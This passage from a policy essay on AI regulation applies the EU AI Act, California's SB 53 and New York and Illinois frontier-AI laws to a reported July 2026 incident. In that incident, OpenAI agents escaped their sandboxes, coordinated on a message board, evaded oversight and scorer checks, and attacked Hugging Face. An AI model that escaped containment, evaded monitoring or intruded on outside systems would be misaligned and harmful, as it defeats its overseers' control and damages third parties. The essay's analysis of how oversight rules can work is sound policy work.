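The rest of the draft had a bigger gap. It sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as hiring or lending, so a model with many uses had no obvious place in it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while EU legislators were still debating the draft, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024. If they had finished two years earlier, the Act would have contained very little about the systems that soon mattered most.

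The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Passing the law early gave Europe a workable definition but did not prevent the delay, and companies that prepared for the original date paid for work their slower rivals could put off.

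### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

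New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must then publish safety frameworks and are required to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

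The three mainly require developers to state what precautions they take and to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. None requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as Russell's licensing scheme would.

### What these laws would have required in July 2026

Only California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 applies fairly well to the period before the attack. It requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. OpenAI therefore had to plan for roughly this kind of event, although it could choose most of the precautions itself.

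SB 53 is less well suited to the aftermath of the attack. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, bodily injury or an actual catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody died in the attack, and the exposure of five customer datasets does not appear to have caused damage on that scale.

The remaining part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California could argue that the agents were trying to learn how to get past the scorer's checks, and that OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. OpenAI could reply that most of the agents evaded its controls without deceiving anyone.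 So it is uncertain whether the law required OpenAI to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

The news would have come sooner under New York's shorter deadline, but only if the attack counted as a critical safety incident under New York law. A deadline also doesn't help when nobody recognises a warning sign, such as the message board that an OpenAI team saw an agent using in late May.

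An Illinois audit could have helped earlier if the auditors had checked whether the sandboxes were really closed off from the internet. But an audit in early 2026 would have come before the late-May warning, and one at the end of the year would have come after the attack.

The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They required OpenAI to assess and reduce serious risks, test its models for weaknesses, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Exposing the data might therefore count as a serious incident if the data included personal information about Europeans.

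OpenAI could object that the Act does not cover testing before a model reaches the market, at least for any model it had not yet released. Regulators could answer that the Act expects developers to manage these risks throughout a model's life. The postponed high-risk duties would probably have made no difference, because they apply to uses such as hiring and lending.

A better reporting rule would depend on what the system did. It could require a developer to report within days whenever its system enters an outside computer without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Aviation authorities already collect reports of near misses because a harmless failure can reveal the cause of a later disaster.

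### Choosing what triggers a rule

Legislators like computing power as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before a model has done anything. A common formula multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies it to Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

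6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while California's threshold is 10^26. A model between the two exceeds only the European threshold. Osogami calls such thresholds arbitrary, and the gap between these two supports that criticism.

Computing power also measures only part of the danger. The thresholds do not count the computing an agent does while working, and if an agent keeps retraining itself, its training has no clear end. Running 1,200 copies of a model does not change how much computing went into training it, but the number of copies mattered a great deal in July 2026.

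Under Osogami's alternative, a rule based on sequences of actions, regulators could allow a slightly longer sequence once experience had shown that shorter ones were very low-risk. This is closer to what people are worried about, but agents that cooperate can divide a long job into short ones. Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions in the attack, and about 700 agents joined it, an average of only

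17,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 24 actions each.

The agents took other steps too, and some did far more than others. Still, a regulator would have to count the group's actions together, which is difficult if the agents belong to different companies.

A computing-power threshold is good enough for deciding which companies must register, publish plans and admit auditors, because setting it badly only creates some unnecessary paperwork or leaves out some useful paperwork. Duties to report an incident or compensate a victim should depend on what the system did. Otherwise a victim could lose a claim because the model that caused the harm fell just below the threshold.

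### Choosing who owes the duty

A duty placed on a company can still apply after a complete change in technology. In Britain, the company designated as the self-driving entity is responsible for how a car drives, whether the software follows written rules or learns from video. O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing duties on the AI system itself, which would work only if engineers can build systems that reliably follow the law.

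The British approach assumes that some company stays in control. That is reasonable for cars, which are registered, need public roads and are easy for the police to stop. A downloaded agent needs only a computer to run, and its developer may have no further contact with it.

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a useful answer, though the EU never enacted it. The proposal would have held "operators" liable and defined them by what they do. A frontend operator benefits from using the system and has some control over its risk. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. If a system had several operators, they would be jointly liable. This definition would cover both a company selling access to an agent and a person running a downloaded one at home, though the victim would still have to find that person.

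### Building in review

Every AI law will need correction, so it matters who can change it and how fast. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold and add to its list of high-risk uses without a new Act, though Parliament and the member states can object. The European system is quicker, but it gives officials more power over which businesses the law covers.

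The 2020 resolution would have required the Commission to review its list of high-risk systems at least every six months. Parliament worried that a new system might otherwise go on sale before anyone had classified it, and so operate without compulsory insurance. Six months is slow by recent standards, since OpenAI's first sighting of the message board and the attack were less than three months apart.

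Reviews can keep definitions current, but in an emergency someone needs the power to act at once. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a regulator that finds a fault in a self-driving system will be able to suspend the system's authorisation without waiting for the yearly assessment of the whole fleet. SB 53 gives California no similar power over an AI model. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it has had to sue under older, more general laws to make OpenAI change how it tests its agents.
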